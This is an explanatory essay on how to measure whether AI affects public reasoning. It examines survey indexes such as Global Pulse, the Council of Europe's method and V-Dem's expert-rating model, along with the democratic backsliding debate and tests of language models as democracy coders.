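Global Pulse surveys people in many countries about AI every two months. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that studies how the public can help steer new technology, runs the survey. Brandon Jackson explains in *Introducing the Global Pulse Indicators* that the surveys are this frequent because a large social change may be hard to recognise while it is happening.

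The questions cover the spread of AI, trust in chatbots, and the risks and benefits of technology. People report how often they notice AI systems, whether their employers expect them to use AI, whether they turn to it for personal advice, and whether AI agents act for them without supervision. They compare their trust in chatbots with their trust in doctors, faith leaders and officials. They also judge whether various technologies are worth their risks, and whether AI will make things such as the cost of living and their free time better or worse over the next decade.

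In the first results, respondents trusted family doctors most to act in their best interest, followed by chatbots, with elected representatives, civil servants and faith leaders lower. Respondents also trusted chatbots more than the companies that build them, which Jackson considers unusual because trust in a service normally matches trust in its provider. He worries that a chatbot can seem caring without having a doctor's duty of care.

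Only 29% answered no when asked directly whether they trusted AI more than their elected representatives, but some of the other 71% may have been unsure rather than answering yes. Jackson's account gives no sample size, list of countries or description of how the project finds its respondents. If they join online, they probably use AI more than other people in their countries, which would make high trust in chatbots less surprising.

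When surveys are this frequent, real changes between rounds are hard to distinguish from chance. If 1,000 randomly chosen people answered in each round, and about half of them said they trusted chatbots, that share could easily move by four percentage points between rounds by chance. A real trend of one point per round would take most of a year to stand out, though that is still much faster than with PISA.

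Global Pulse is useful mainly as a record of people's exposure to AI. It can show how quickly people in different places start to ask chatbots for advice, which anyone studying AI's effects will need to know. But it will miss some exposure, because people can't report AI they don't notice, such as the system that ranks their news feed.

Questions about trust in chatbots and about AI's overall impact are a poor guide to whether AI improves collective epistemics. The trust questions don't measure whether the chatbots deserve trust, so a rise in trust could be good or bad. The impact questions measure what people believe about AI's impact, and those beliefs could be wrong for the same reasons that make AI a concern.

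### Comparing policy with practice

The Council of Europe's method, from 2026, is the most cautious of the four about what its numbers mean. It belongs to RESIST, a project that helps European governments plan their responses to disinformation. In *Strengthening societal resilience to disinformation in Europe*, the Council describes a separate assessment of five policy areas, which are education, the media, media and information literacy, youth participation and culture. Each area gets three scores from 1 to 5:

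- Context comes from existing statistics, such as PISA results, ratings of media pluralism and surveys on exposure to disinformation.
- Institutions come from a questionnaire in which the national authorities say which laws, strategies and programmes they have.
- Practice comes from a similar questionnaire for civil society organisations, which say what they see on the ground.

The Council does not combine the three into one number or rank countries. It points out that some states, especially those near a hostile power, face more disinformation through no fault of their own.

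Keeping the scores separate shows where respondents disagree. If a government's answers earn a 5 for media literacy but civil society groups' answers earn a 2, the policies may be mostly unimplemented. A single average of 3.5 would hide this gap. The comparison also helps check the answers of officials, who have a reason to describe their own work favourably.

Several of the questions involve AI. Officials report whether the national curriculum covers the risks of AI and whether teachers learn about deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images). Civil society groups report whether they see any teaching about AI-generated media. These answers could change within a year, but they describe the response to AI, which often grows because the problem has grown. For example, a government that introduced deepfake lessons after a wave of fake videos would gain points even though the problem had worsened.

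The context scores have the same weakness as the Media Literacy Index, because the Council of Europe calculates most of them relative to the EU average. It then sorts the results into five broad bands, which hides smaller changes. Suppose that on average 40% of people in EU countries say they often come across disinformation, with a standard deviation of ten points between countries. A country at 36% gets a 3, and it still gets a 3 if its figure rises to 44% and the average doesn't change. The bands do keep one extreme figure from dominating, and they may be precise enough for a government deciding where to spend money.

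### What could register an effect of AI

Expert judgement can respond to events faster than official statistics. For one edition of the Disinformation Resilience Index, researchers combined desk research with interviews of media experts, officials and NGO leaders. According to AMO, a Czech research institute, they asked how Russia's invasion of Ukraine had changed each country's vulnerability. They could ask the same question about AI. But experts' answers may also reflect a shared pessimism. In a survey by the IPIE, 72% of experts expected the global information environment to get worse.

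The table covers only whether an effect of AI would be likely to show up in the four measures described above. Showing that AI caused a change in them would take further evidence.

| Measure | What it measures | How often | Would an effect of AI show up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic Vulnerability index | Perceived exposure to disinformation, distrust of news media, disorientation | Once, with European data from 2018 | Not in a single snapshot. Repeated surveys would register changes in how people feel, including those caused by warnings |
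| Media Literacy Index | Press freedom, education, trust in other people, online participation | Every one to three years | Very unlikely. Most of the data are old, and a decline shared by all countries would disappear |
| Global Pulse | Reported AI use, trust in AI, views of its impact | Every two months | Changes in use and attitudes would, but not changes in what people know or how well they reason |
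| Council of Europe method | Context, official policies, civil society's view of practice | When a country takes part | Policy responses to AI would. Effects on the public mostly would not |

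## How can ratings from experts who disagree be made comparable?

Some features of an information environment are hard to capture by counting. Lindberg and Medzihorsky (2020), in *Data for Politics*, give the example of counting the journalists whom the authorities harass for critical reporting. In most years the count would be zero both in Sweden, where journalists can criticise the government freely, and in North Korea, where nobody dares to. Newspaper corrections pose the same problem, since a paper that prints none may be careful or may have nobody checking. An expert who knows the country can tell these situations apart.

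Experts differ in how strictly they apply a scale, and every year some leave and others replace them, so a trend line of simple averages would partly reflect who answered. V-Dem uses a statistical model to separate changes in a country from changes in its panel of experts.

### A question about public reasoning

Of everything V-Dem measures, its survey on deliberation comes closest to public reasoning. One question in it, which Our World in Data's *Justified political positions* (2026) reproduces, is about how far political leaders give "public and reasoned justifications for their positions" before an important policy decision. Experts judge the style most typical of prominent national leaders and choose one of four answers:

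- 0: Leaders only say what should happen, as in "We must cut spending."
- 1: They give reasons, but these tend to be illogical or false. The example is that the state is inefficient, which doesn't show that spending cuts would help.
- 2: They tend to give one simple reason, such as that taxpayers cannot afford the current programmes.
- 3: They give fuller and more nuanced reasons, for instance by adding that higher taxes would hurt growth and that borrowing would cause inflation.

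Other questions in the survey cover whether leaders appeal to the common good, respect counterarguments and consult widely, and whether the public takes part in the debate. All of them concern politics, and mostly leaders, so a country could score well even if its citizens reasoned badly about medicine or money.

Two experts who followed the same debates could easily choose different answers. One might think that most politicians give simple but sound reasons, and answer 2. The other might notice gaps in the logic and answer 1.

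### From a true value to a rating

*The V–Dem Measurement Model* (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026) assumes that in any given year a country has a true value, z, for the quality being rated. This value is a latent trait, meaning that nobody can observe it directly. It lies on a continuous scale where 0 is roughly the average for all countries and years.

Each expert perceives this value with some error:

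> perception = z + error

Experts with a smaller typical error size, s, are more reliable because their perceptions stay closer to the true value.

The expert then turns this perception into one of the four answers, which the model represents with three personal thresholds, t1, t2 and t3. A perception below t1 becomes a 0, one between t1 and t2 a 1, one between t2 and t3 a 2, and one above t3 a 3. A strict expert has high thresholds, so leaders must argue better to get the same answer. Systematic differences of this kind are called differential item functioning, a term from educational testing.

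Together these assumptions give the probability of each answer. For an answer of 2, it is

> P(answer is 2) = F((t3 − z) / s) − F((t2 − z) / s)

F(x) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below x. The first term is the chance that the perception falls below the upper threshold, and the second removes the cases where it also falls below the lower one. The other answers work the same way, except that 0 has no lower threshold and 3 has no upper one.

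Suppose a country's true value is 0.5. The table gives the chance of each answer from four invented experts.

| Expert | Thresholds | Typical error (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | −1, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 16% | 68% | 16% |
| Lenient | −2, −1, 0 | 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 16% | 84% |
| Strict | 0, 1, 2 | 0.5 | 16% | 68% | 16% | 0% |
| Unreliable | −1, 0, 1 | 2 | 23% | 17% | 20% | 40% |

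The strict expert is as well informed as the typical one but is most likely to answer 1. That answer is useful to anyone who knows the expert's thresholds. The unreliable expert has the same thresholds as the typical one but could give almost any answer, so the rating contains little information. In V-Dem's model, an expert's weight is proportional to 1/s, so the unreliable expert counts a quarter as much as each of the others.

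The model estimates these thresholds and errors together with the true values, by finding the combination that best fits all the ratings. An expert who regularly rates the same cases one step lower than colleagues do probably has higher thresholds, while one whose ratings bear no relation to theirs is probably unreliable. Because the estimates depend on comparing experts with one another, the model cannot remove a bias that all of them share. It would also give little weight to a lone expert who was right when everybody else was wrong.

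### When a lenient expert leaves

Suppose five experts rate this country, four of them typical and one lenient. In the second year, the strict expert replaces the lenient one. The country doesn't change, and for simplicity, nobody makes errors. All six experts have also rated three other cases.

| Case | Lenient expert | Each typical expert | Strict expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared case A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
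| Shared case B | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Shared case C | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| The country, first year | 3 | 2 | not yet recruited |
| The country, second year | has left | 2 | 1 |

The plain average falls from 2.2 to 1.8. On a scale from 0 to 3, this would look like a real decline in public reasoning. If the change of experts came in a year when chatbots spread quickly, somebody would probably attribute the decline to chatbots.

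The shared cases show that the strict expert's thresholds are well above the lenient expert's. Under the thresholds in the earlier table, a 3 from the lenient expert means that the country's true value is above 0. A 2 from a typical expert and a 1 from the strict expert both mean that it is between 0 and 1. Both years' ratings are therefore consistent with the same true value, so the apparent decline disappears.

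Without the shared cases, the strict expert's 1 could mean that the expert has a strict standard or that the country has got worse. The four experts who stayed help because they still answer 2. But a single case isn't enough to distinguish a strict standard from an ordinary mistake, and if most of the panel had left at once, there would be very little evidence either way.

V-Dem's actual correction is more cautious than this. Pemstein and colleagues start from the assumption that experts on the same country have similar thresholds, so it would take many shared ratings to establish differences as large as those in the example. The model's starting estimate for each country is the experts' average rating, weighted by their stated confidence. Where shared ratings are scarce, the final score stays close to that average and keeps some of its faults.

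### Where the shared cases come from

Most V-Dem experts know only one country well enough to rate it. Experts on Japan can be compared with one another fairly easily because they rate the same years, but they may have no case in common with the experts on Ghana. Creating this overlap is called bridging, and V-Dem does it in three ways.

Anchoring vignettes are the simplest method. Each vignette briefly describes an invented country, without a name or date, and gives the information needed to answer one survey question. Experts from anywhere can rate it, and since they all read the same text, differences in their answers mostly reflect how they use the scale. The writers place each vignette at the boundary between two neighbouring answers, where it gives the most information about the point at which each expert switches from one answer to the other.

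According to Coppedge and colleagues, V-Dem's first batch, in 2015–16, had 116 vignettes for 31 questions, and 599 experts rated them. Vignettes now cover nearly every question that experts answer. They are optional, and an expert who agrees to do them typically gets vignettes for a random fifth of the questions in a survey. In 2018 V-Dem replaced the roughly 20% of vignettes that experts had ranked least consistently.

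Experts who rate several real countries also help make ratings comparable. About 600 "bridge coders", roughly 12% of all V-Dem experts, have rated at least one extra country over a long period. About 350 "lateral coders" have rated several countries for a single date, usually 1 January 2012. These ratings matter because experts from different countries apply different standards. Coppedge and colleagues tested many personal characteristics and found that only country of origin consistently predicted ratings, and that experts judged their own countries more harshly.

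When V-Dem replaces an expert, the newcomer also rates earlier years that the previous panel covered, so that old and new ratings can be compared. If the newcomers average half a point lower than the original experts for those years, V-Dem adds half a point to their ratings when it calculates the starting estimate. Since 2020, new experts have also rated 1900, 1925, 1950, 1975 and 2000, so that they think about the whole period before they rate the present.

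The need for this became clear when experts on the 19th century also rated the years from 1900 to 1920. They tended to give those years higher scores than experts on the modern period did, probably because they were used to much less democratic countries. Similarly, an expert who starts work in 2030 may see as normal a volume of machine-written news that would have alarmed an expert in 2020. If the later expert also rates 2020, researchers can at least see the difference.

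### How precise the scores are

V-Dem publishes each score with an interval that, according to the model, has a 68% chance of containing the true value. The interval is wider when fewer experts rate a case, when they disagree, or when they seem unreliable. As a rule of thumb, Pemstein and colleagues suggest being reasonably confident that a score has changed between two years if the intervals for those years do not overlap.

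V-Dem aims for five experts per question and country, and for the 2026 data it recruited an average of 5.1. Suppose each expert's typical error is 1, about the same as the spread between countries. With five experts, the model's formula gives an interval that extends about 0.41 either side of the score, even if researchers could read the experts' perceptions directly. Two years' scores would have to differ by more than 0.8 before their intervals stopped overlapping. The thresholds in the earlier example were only 1 apart, so a country could move most of the way from one answer to the next without a clear result.

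Adding experts would reduce the margin slowly, to about 0.30 with ten experts and 0.22 with 20. Actual intervals are usually wider, because experts give only whole-number answers and researchers must also estimate the thresholds.

A score based on very few experts is unstable, because one expert's departure can move it more than any real change in the country. *Digital Society Survey Codebook* (Mechkova, Pemstein and colleagues, 2026) therefore strongly advises against using scores based on three or fewer experts.

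The model clearly improves on plain averages in some cases. Pemstein and colleagues compare the two methods using ratings of political killings in the Netherlands since 1900. The 95% intervals around the plain averages for the years of Nazi occupation overlapped substantially with those for all the other periods, but under the model the occupation was clearly worse.

An earlier version of the model also produced a false decline. It assumed that every country was average before taking the ratings into account. It gave the Netherlands a lower score for 2013–14 than for the years before, even though this was the only period in which all the experts agreed that there were no political killings. Several experts had stopped taking part, so the assumption carried more weight and pulled the score towards the middle. V-Dem fixed this by starting from the experts' average instead, but the error is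 a reason to check whether the number of raters changed whenever a score falls suddenly.

Gradual change is also hard to detect. Many experts rate long periods as a block, and the coding website lets them drag one answer across many years. Pemstein and colleagues therefore treat any stretch in which no expert changes a rating as a single observation, so that repeated answers don't make the experts look more reliable than they are. But if AI slowly weakened public reasoning, the score would stay flat until the decline crossed at least one expert's threshold for changing a rating. Having experts with different thresholds helps, because one of them is likely to change a rating before the others do.

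Pemstein and colleagues are also investigating a simpler task, in which experts only say which of two cases ranks higher. An expert who struggles to score 2026 might still be able to say whether it was better than 2022.

### Do experts understand the deliberation questions?

Vieira (2024) tested this in *A Pilot Study using Anchoring Vignettes and the Rasch Probabilistic Model*, a master's dissertation at PUC-Rio, a university in Rio de Janeiro, using V-Dem's vignette data for the seven questions in the deliberation survey. Vieira took the lowest and highest vignettes for each question, 14 in total, and 142 experts had rated all of them. An expert's answer counted as correct if it was one of the two answers that the vignette was meant to lie between.

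The Rasch model comes from educational testing. It places people and test items on one scale, and the probability of a correct answer depends only on the difference between the person's ability and the item's difficulty:

> P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

When a person's ability equals an item's difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. If an item fits the model, more able people get it right more often, at roughly the rates the model predicts. A poor fit suggests that something else, such as confusing wording, affects the answers.

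Most experts did reasonably well, but three of the 14 items fitted badly:

| Vignette | Correct answers (of 142) | Likely source of confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest for how wide and independent public debate is | 72 | Answers 1 and 2 both describe debate that is allowed but largely excludes ordinary people |
| Highest for reasoned justification | 80 | Answer 1 covers faulty reasons and answer 2 a single simple reason, which can be hard to tell apart |
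| Highest for appeals to the common good | 93 | Answers 2 and 3 both describe a mixture of the common good and narrower interests |

The first item also worked differently for experts from different continents, which appear in the data only as letters. Experts from one continent did better on it than their overall ability predicted, and experts from another did worse.

The explanations are partly guesswork, because Vieira could see the questions but not the text of the vignettes. A badly written vignette could have produced the same results. Vieira's method also treats a strict answer as a mistake, whereas V-Dem's model can correct for an expert who is consistently strict.

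Explaining away all the answers on reasoned justification would be harder. The vignette was supposed to describe leaders who argue well, yet 48 experts gave it a 1 and 14 gave it a 0. In a random group of five of the 142 experts, there is nearly a 40% chance that most answered 0 or 1. These experts had all read the same short text, whereas experts on a real country have read different newspapers and remember different speeches, so they have more to disagree about.

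### Adapting the method to AI

V-Dem's surveys already include one on online politics, the Digital Society Survey. It covers false information from governments and parties, censorship, online harassment and the polarisation of online media, but none of its question titles mentions AI. A measure of collective epistemics would need new questions, and Vieira's results suggest that the answers to each should differ in only one respect. For example, experts could judge how many of the false claims that become widely known in a country receive a correction that reaches most of the people who saw them:

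- 0: hardly any
- 1: some, but fewer than half
- 2: more than half, but not nearly all
- 3: nearly all

Here is a vignette meant to fall between 0 and 1:

> Most news sites publish articles written by AI, and few employ anyone to check them. When a false report claimed that a manufacturer had withdrawn a common vaccine, dozens of sites copied it within a day. Scientists published a correction, but only one newspaper carried it. The country's most popular chatbots repeated the false report for months. Most false claims spread this way, and corrections only occasionally reach the people who saw the original claim.

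And one meant to fall between 2 and 3:

> Most news sites publish articles drafted by AI, and editors check each one against its sources. Other AI systems look for false claims that are spreading and draft corrections for human reviewers to approve. When a false report claimed that a manufacturer had withdrawn a common vaccine, most people who had seen it saw a correction within two days. The country's most popular chatbots soon gave the right answer. Most other false claims are handled the same way, although some in minority languages go uncorrected.

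Both countries use a lot of AI, but for different purposes. An expert who regards AI as harmful might give them similar scores, while one who answers the question should score them far apart. A third vignette could repeat the second with people doing all the work instead of AI. If experts rated it higher than the AI version, their opinion of AI would be affecting a score meant to describe corrections.

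These drafts would need testing on a few dozen experts before anyone relied on them. The phrase "widely known", for instance, may mean a million people to one expert and ten thousand to another.

Vignettes give experts all the relevant facts, but experts rating a real country lack some of them. They cannot see private chatbot conversations, and personalised news feeds and undisclosed use of AI in newsrooms and ministries are nearly as hard to observe.

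Experts asked how accurate chatbot answers are in a country would probably rely on their own conversations and on press reports. Professors may ask different questions from most people and pay for better models. Five experts could agree closely, and the published interval would be narrow even though none of them knew the answer. V-Dem collects a confidence rating from 1 to 100 with every answer, which might reveal some of this uncertainty, but only if experts realise how little they know about other people's chatbot use. It would be safer to use experts for public institutions and behaviour, and to study private AI use by other means.

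### What it would cost

V-Dem's founders expected to finish in two or three years with a few research assistants, some spreadsheets and less than $1 million. Lindberg and Medzihorsky report that they spent over $4.5 million between 2010 and 2016, not counting thousands of hours that universities paid for. Running the project then cost about $1 million a year. Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026) recount in *Organization and Management* that a pilot in 12 countries had shown, among other things, that each question needed more experts. The project now has a network of more than 5,000 experts and about 6,800 scripts for processing the data.

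A new project could avoid much of this by adding a survey to an existing project. The Digital Society Project did this with V-Dem's experts, software and statistical model, using money from Facebook for the first round of data collection. Even then, a single survey with five experts in each of V-Dem's 182 countries would need about 910 people.

Accurate predictions of V-Dem scores are weak evidence that language models could replace the experts. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which tests AI methods on tasks from political science, includes one in which a model must predict a V-Dem score from only the country's name, the year and the question. V-Dem's scores were public before developers trained these models, so a correct prediction may come partly from memory. A model could not rely on memory in this way for a new question about AI and public knowledge, because there would be no published scores.

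Studies of AI's effects would probably work better with fewer countries and larger panels. Twenty experts in each of 20 countries would be 400 people, fewer than half as many as a worldwide survey needs, and under the earlier assumptions each score would have about half the margin of error. The results would not cover most of the world, and smaller countries may not have 20 qualified people. But a trend that researchers can distinguish from chance is more useful, even if it covers only 20 countries instead of 182.

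## Can experts tell a real decline from general pessimism?

A panel of 20 experts gives a steadier score than a panel of five, but only if the experts make different mistakes. Adding experts doesn't help with a bias they all share, and neither does V-Dem's statistical model. If experts read more alarming stories about AI every year and gradually rated their countries lower, the scores would fall and their uncertainty intervals would stay narrow, just as they might in a real decline.

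Political scientists have been arguing about this problem since 2023 in the context of democratic backsliding, the weakening of democratic institutions, usually by the leaders who run them.

### The case against the downward trend

V-Dem and Freedom House both show a modest fall in the world's average level of democracy during the 2010s, and both depend heavily on expert judgement. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng checked for the same fall using facts that take little judgement to record, such as who won an election. Leaders who ban rivals or take over the media mostly do so to stay in power, so if more of them were succeeding, ruling parties should be losing elections less often.

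Little and Meng found little sign of this:

- Ruling parties have lost elections at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s.
- Winners' shares of the vote in presidential elections, and of seats in legislatures, have fallen slightly.
- An index of whether several parties can compete rose from about 0.7 to 0.95 in the 1990s, on a scale from 0 to 1, and then held steady.
- Between 2000 and 2018, leaders reached the end of their permitted time in office 234 times and tried to evade the limit 60 times, with no clear trend.
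- The number of journalists in jail has risen since about 2000, but the number murdered for their work has fallen since about 2008.

They averaged 12 such indicators, leaving out the figures on journalists, and the resulting index was almost as high in 2020 as it had ever been.

Little and Meng suspect that experts' standards or information have changed. In their model, all experts in a given year share the same bias, and

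> change in average score = real change + change in shared bias

A growing bias distorts the trend, but a constant one cancels out, like the constant survey error in the example of the town. Little and Meng point out that *New York Times* articles using the terms "democratic backsliding" or "democratic erosion" became much more common in the 2010s. This is at most suggestive of a growing bias, since journalists would also write more about backsliding if there were more of it.

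Leaders may instead have switched to subtler methods of undermining democracy, which experts notice but simple counts don't capture. Little and Meng accept that this may be part of the answer, but they question why leaders aren't winning more elections if these methods work. They claim only that the evidence for a worldwide decline is weaker than most people think, not that they have shown democracy to be stable.

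### Problems with the objective indicators

Knutsen, Marquardt and eight colleagues connected with V-Dem replied to Little and Meng in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* that "objective" indicators involve more judgement than they appear to. In one election dataset that Little and Meng used, pairs of coders agreed on 83% of cases on average, but on only 58% for the indicator with the least agreement.

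They also object that the indicators set a very low bar. A legislature gets the top mark on one indicator if its largest party holds less than 75% of the seats. China gets a perfect score of 1.00 on the combined index every year from 1982 to 2017, because the index has data on only four indicators for China and the Chinese constitution limited presidents' terms. Turkey scores highest in 1980, the year the army seized power.

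Little and Meng, in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, reply that they built the index to summarise a global trend, not to score single countries. This is a fair answer to the Turkish example if such errors are random, because random errors mostly cancel out across 200 countries. But it doesn't address the low bar, which applies everywhere. If most countries already get the maximum score on an indicator because its bar is low, it will show little decline until the damage is severe.

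Missing data may also bias the result. Knutsen and colleagues found that the indicators were more often missing for countries where democracy was declining, so the averages would understate the decline. However, they identified those countries using V-Dem's scores, which Little and Meng doubt.

Knutsen and colleagues then looked for signs of pessimism in V-Dem's data. General pessimism among experts should lower scores almost everywhere, but between 2012 and 2022 V-Dem's electoral index fell clearly in 32 countries, rose clearly in 11 and did not clearly change in more than 100. In the countries that declined, scores for freedom of expression and the treatment of civil society tended to fall, while scores for the conduct of elections were the least likely to fall. This pattern conflicts less with Little and Meng's findings than the tone of the debate suggests, because their indicators mostly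 concern elections.

V-Dem's experts can also revise their old ratings. If they had become harsher judges, one would expect some of them to have lowered their earlier scores. Fewer than 1.4% changed any of the scores that Knutsen and colleagues examined, and those who did were not consistently more negative. This is limited evidence that standards have held steady, because an expert whose standards have drifted may not bother to revisit old answers. Little and Meng welcome these checks but note that none of them directly tests for a shared bias that changes over time.

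Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues combine the two approaches in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*. They trained a model to predict each country's expert-based score from 26 observable facts, such as parties' vote shares and changes of government. They trained it only on years before 2000, when few people were talking about backsliding, and then used it to predict scores for later years. If the decline existed only in experts' minds, the predicted scores shouldn't fall.

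The predicted scores for V-Dem's electoral index also fall, but later and by less than the actual scores. The actual index dropped from 0.531 in 2012 to 0.494 in 2022. The predicted version peaked at 0.553 in 2017 and stood at 0.542 in 2022, a drop about a third as large and well within the margin of error. Freedom House's actual and predicted scores moved in opposite directions. The actual average fell from 0.586 in 2005 to 0.526 in 2022, while the prediction rose from 0.607 to 0.641. Around 2006, Freedom House reworded several questions and went from 14 analysts to 23, so a change of method may explain some of that gap.

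When a model's prediction differs from the experts' rating, the difference alone isn't enough to tell which one is wrong. A model trained on 20th-century leaders, for example, would miss methods that leaders have adopted since.

### An experiment on V-Dem's experts

In *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (2025), Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues tested more directly whether pessimism about the world makes experts rate their own countries more harshly. They attached a short voluntary survey to V-Dem's 2024 round of ratings, and 334 of 1,681 eligible experts completed it. The experts gave their overall impression of how democracy had changed over the past decade, worldwide and in the country they knew best. They chose from five answers, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial increase).

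Of the experts, 88% thought that democracy had declined worldwide, and 68% expected it to decline over the next decade. Those who were more pessimistic about the world also tended to be more pessimistic about their own country. General pessimism may affect how experts judge their own country, but experts who see democracy weaken at home may also assume that the same is happening elsewhere.

Marquardt and colleagues randomised the order of the questions to separate a real decline from general pessimism. About half of the experts answered the global question first, which primed them to think about worldwide decline. The others answered about their own country first. Both groups also rated the trend in their country's restaurants, which have no obvious connection to democracy.

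| Trend in the expert's own country | Own country first | Global question first | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.02) |
| Restaurant quality | 0.71 | 0.63 | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.02) |

Thinking about global democracy made the experts more pessimistic about restaurants, but the difference in their views of democracy could be due to chance. Marquardt and colleagues take this as evidence that experts can keep a general mood from affecting their judgements in their own field.

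The numbers support a weaker conclusion. Neighbouring answers are 0.25 apart, so the interval for democracy runs from a drop of nearly half a step to a very slight rise. The researchers calculated that the survey had an 87% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.10 but only a 34% chance of detecting one of 0.05. The result therefore makes a large effect unlikely but leaves a small one quite possible. The effects on democracy and restaurants also don't clearly differ. The gap between them is 0.04, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.12, so the experiment doesn't show that experts resist the mood better in their own subject.

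A small effect would matter because the decline in dispute is also small. Marquardt and colleagues compared the survey answers with the same experts' V-Dem ratings. On questions about liberal democracy, the average rating fell by 0.03 between 2012 and 2023, on a scale where the top and bottom answers are 1 apart. They used the relationship between pessimism and ratings to simulate different panels. A panel as pessimistic about past global trends as the real one produced a typical change of −0.03, and an equally optimistic panel produced +0.04.

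They call this difference of 0.07 minor, and it is for a single country, since countries differ by far more. But it is more than twice the average decline, so the relationship is too large to ignore when the question is about a global average. This doesn't show that pessimism created the decline, because the simulation rests on a correlation, and experts who see things getting worse in their own country may be pessimistic about the world for that reason.

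The experiment also used a mild treatment. Asking experts about global democracy gives them no new information, and both groups had presumably been reading about backsliding for years. The comparison therefore measures the effect of a reminder, which may be much smaller than the effect of reading such news for a decade.

Only a fifth of the eligible experts chose to take part. Marquardt and colleagues found no sign that participants were more likely to study a declining country or to have given falling ratings, although experts without a doctorate were less likely to join. Random assignment makes the comparison between the two groups fair, but the effect could differ among the experts who didn't take part, who might, for instance, work more hastily and be easier to sway. The 88% figure is less reliable because nobody asked the non-participants what they thought about the world.

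### What "objective" can mean

Part of the disagreement is about the word "objective." Crasnow (2025), in *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science*, separates three uses of it. People can be objective if they are detached from what they study, methods if they guard against error, and accounts of the world if they get something right about their subject.

China's perfect score shows that coders can agree on a measure that is still inaccurate. Anyone can look up whether a constitution limits a president's terms, and coders with opposite politics would record the same answer, but the score is badly wrong about how democratic China is. Knutsen and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately silly measure that counts a country as democratic if "democratic" is in its name. Every coder would agree that North Korea, officially the Democratic People's Republic of Korea, qualifies.

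Crasnow thinks that Little and Meng worry too much about detachment, and proposes judging measures by "coherence objectivity" instead, meaning the extent to which a measure fits with theory, other findings and successful practical use. Crasnow's model is the history of the thermometer, in which scientists used the unreliable sensation of heat to develop instruments, then used the instruments to correct the sensation. Similarly, researchers generally find that democracies do not go to war with one another, so a measure of democracy under which they often did would need a good explanation.

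Crasnow says that this account vindicates neither side of the dispute. For collective epistemics, the account has the same weakness as nomological validation, a lack of established findings to test a new measure against. Coherence is also poor protection against a shared bias. If experts, journalists and theorists all believe that AI is ruining public debate, a falling score will fit with their other beliefs. At least some of the evidence has to come from a source that this belief can't easily influence.

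### A yearly survey of what experts expect

The IPIE, the panel that is reviewing indexes of information environments, has surveyed researchers every year since 2023. The share who expect the information environment to get worse has risen each time:

| Year | Respondents | Expect it to get worse |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 289 | 54% |
| 2024 | More than 400 | 63% |
| 2025 | 438 | 72% |
| 2026 | 470 | About three in four |

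The share of experts who expect a decline measures their forecasts, so it can rise or fall independently of the actual quality of information. Suppose the quality of a country's information, on some perfect scale, goes from 60 to 62 to 64 over three years. A growing share of experts could still predict a fall each year and be wrong every time. Or quality could collapse to 20 and hardly anyone would expect it to go lower, so the share of pessimists would fall just as quality reached its worst. An expert who expects a slight dip also counts the same as one who expects a disaster.

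The survey respondents have changed too. All respondents for IPIE's *Trends in the Global Information Environment* (2023) had written a relevant peer-reviewed article. By the time of *Trust Under Threat* (2025), IPIE was also recruiting through professional associations, academic networks and targeted invitations. Only 17% of the people it approached that year replied, and worried researchers may have been more likely to reply.

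The mix of professions in a survey can affect its results. Weikmann, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *On the same page?*, surveyed almost a hundred academics, journalists and fact checkers in Europe, and the fact checkers were more confident than the others about tackling AI-generated disinformation. If 80% of one group of experts and 45% of another expect things to get worse, the total could rise from 54% to 72% without anyone changing their mind. But the first group would have to grow from about a quarter of respondents to just over three-quarters, so a changing sample could explain some of the rise, though probably not all of it. If the samples were random, chance would rarely produce an 18-point rise, but it could easily produce the last three points.

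The survey most likely reflects a real rise in pessimism among researchers in this field. They may have good reasons, but the survey can't show whether they are right.

The experts' pessimism also gives little support for blaming AI. Respondents to IPIE's *2024 Global Expert Survey* (2024) named the owners of social media platforms, politicians and governments as the biggest threats, although the survey's announcement linked the growing pessimism to the rise of AI. In 2025, three-quarters of respondents called platforms' lack of accountability a big or extreme threat. According to IPIE (2026), unaccountable platforms are still the experts' biggest concern, ahead of generative AI, but worry about generative AI is increasing, especially about AI-generated video. Experts who expect things to get worse in 2027 may therefore be thinking mainly of platform owners.

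### Could language models replace the experts?

Language models might provide ratings free from human moods, since they don't get tired or worry about their reputations. Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025) tested this in *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, using OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3.1 70B. They gave each model the original wording of 54 V-Dem questions about 171 countries in 2023, with no examples or extra training. V-Dem published its 2023 scores after the developers had finished collecting the models' training data, so the models couldn't have memorised them. Their training data could have included the 2022 scores, however, and most countries change little in a year.

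Within each country, the researchers checked whether a model's ratings showed the same strengths and weaknesses as the experts' ratings. The average correlation was 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for Llama. But GPT-4o was consistently more negative than the experts, and Llama was consistently more positive. On answer scales that mostly run from 0 to 3 or 0 to 4, GPT-4o's ratings averaged 0.28 points lower than the experts' and were lower in about 80% of countries. Llama's ratings averaged 0.5 points higher and were higher in 97% of countries.

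Both models matched the experts almost perfectly where the experts agreed with one another, as they do about Denmark and Switzerland. The models differed most from the experts where the experts disagreed among themselves, typically in poorer and less democratic countries, which is where the models' help would have been most useful.

Averaging the two models reduced the gap to about 0.1, because one happened to be more negative than the experts and the other more positive. Weidmann and colleagues could discover this only by comparing the models with the experts. Language models calibrated this way cannot be used to check the experts for bias, because the calibration assumes that the experts are unbiased.

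Newer models have overtaken both GPT-4o and Llama, and the size of the errors has probably changed. But switching models can distort a trend line. A project that used GPT-4o one year and Llama the next would have recorded an average improvement of almost 0.8 points even if nothing had changed in the world. Keeping the same model for ten years would avoid this, but someone would have to give it information about events after its training, and the choice of information could reintroduce the bias. Language models also learn from the same news coverage that may have influenced the experts, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it appears.

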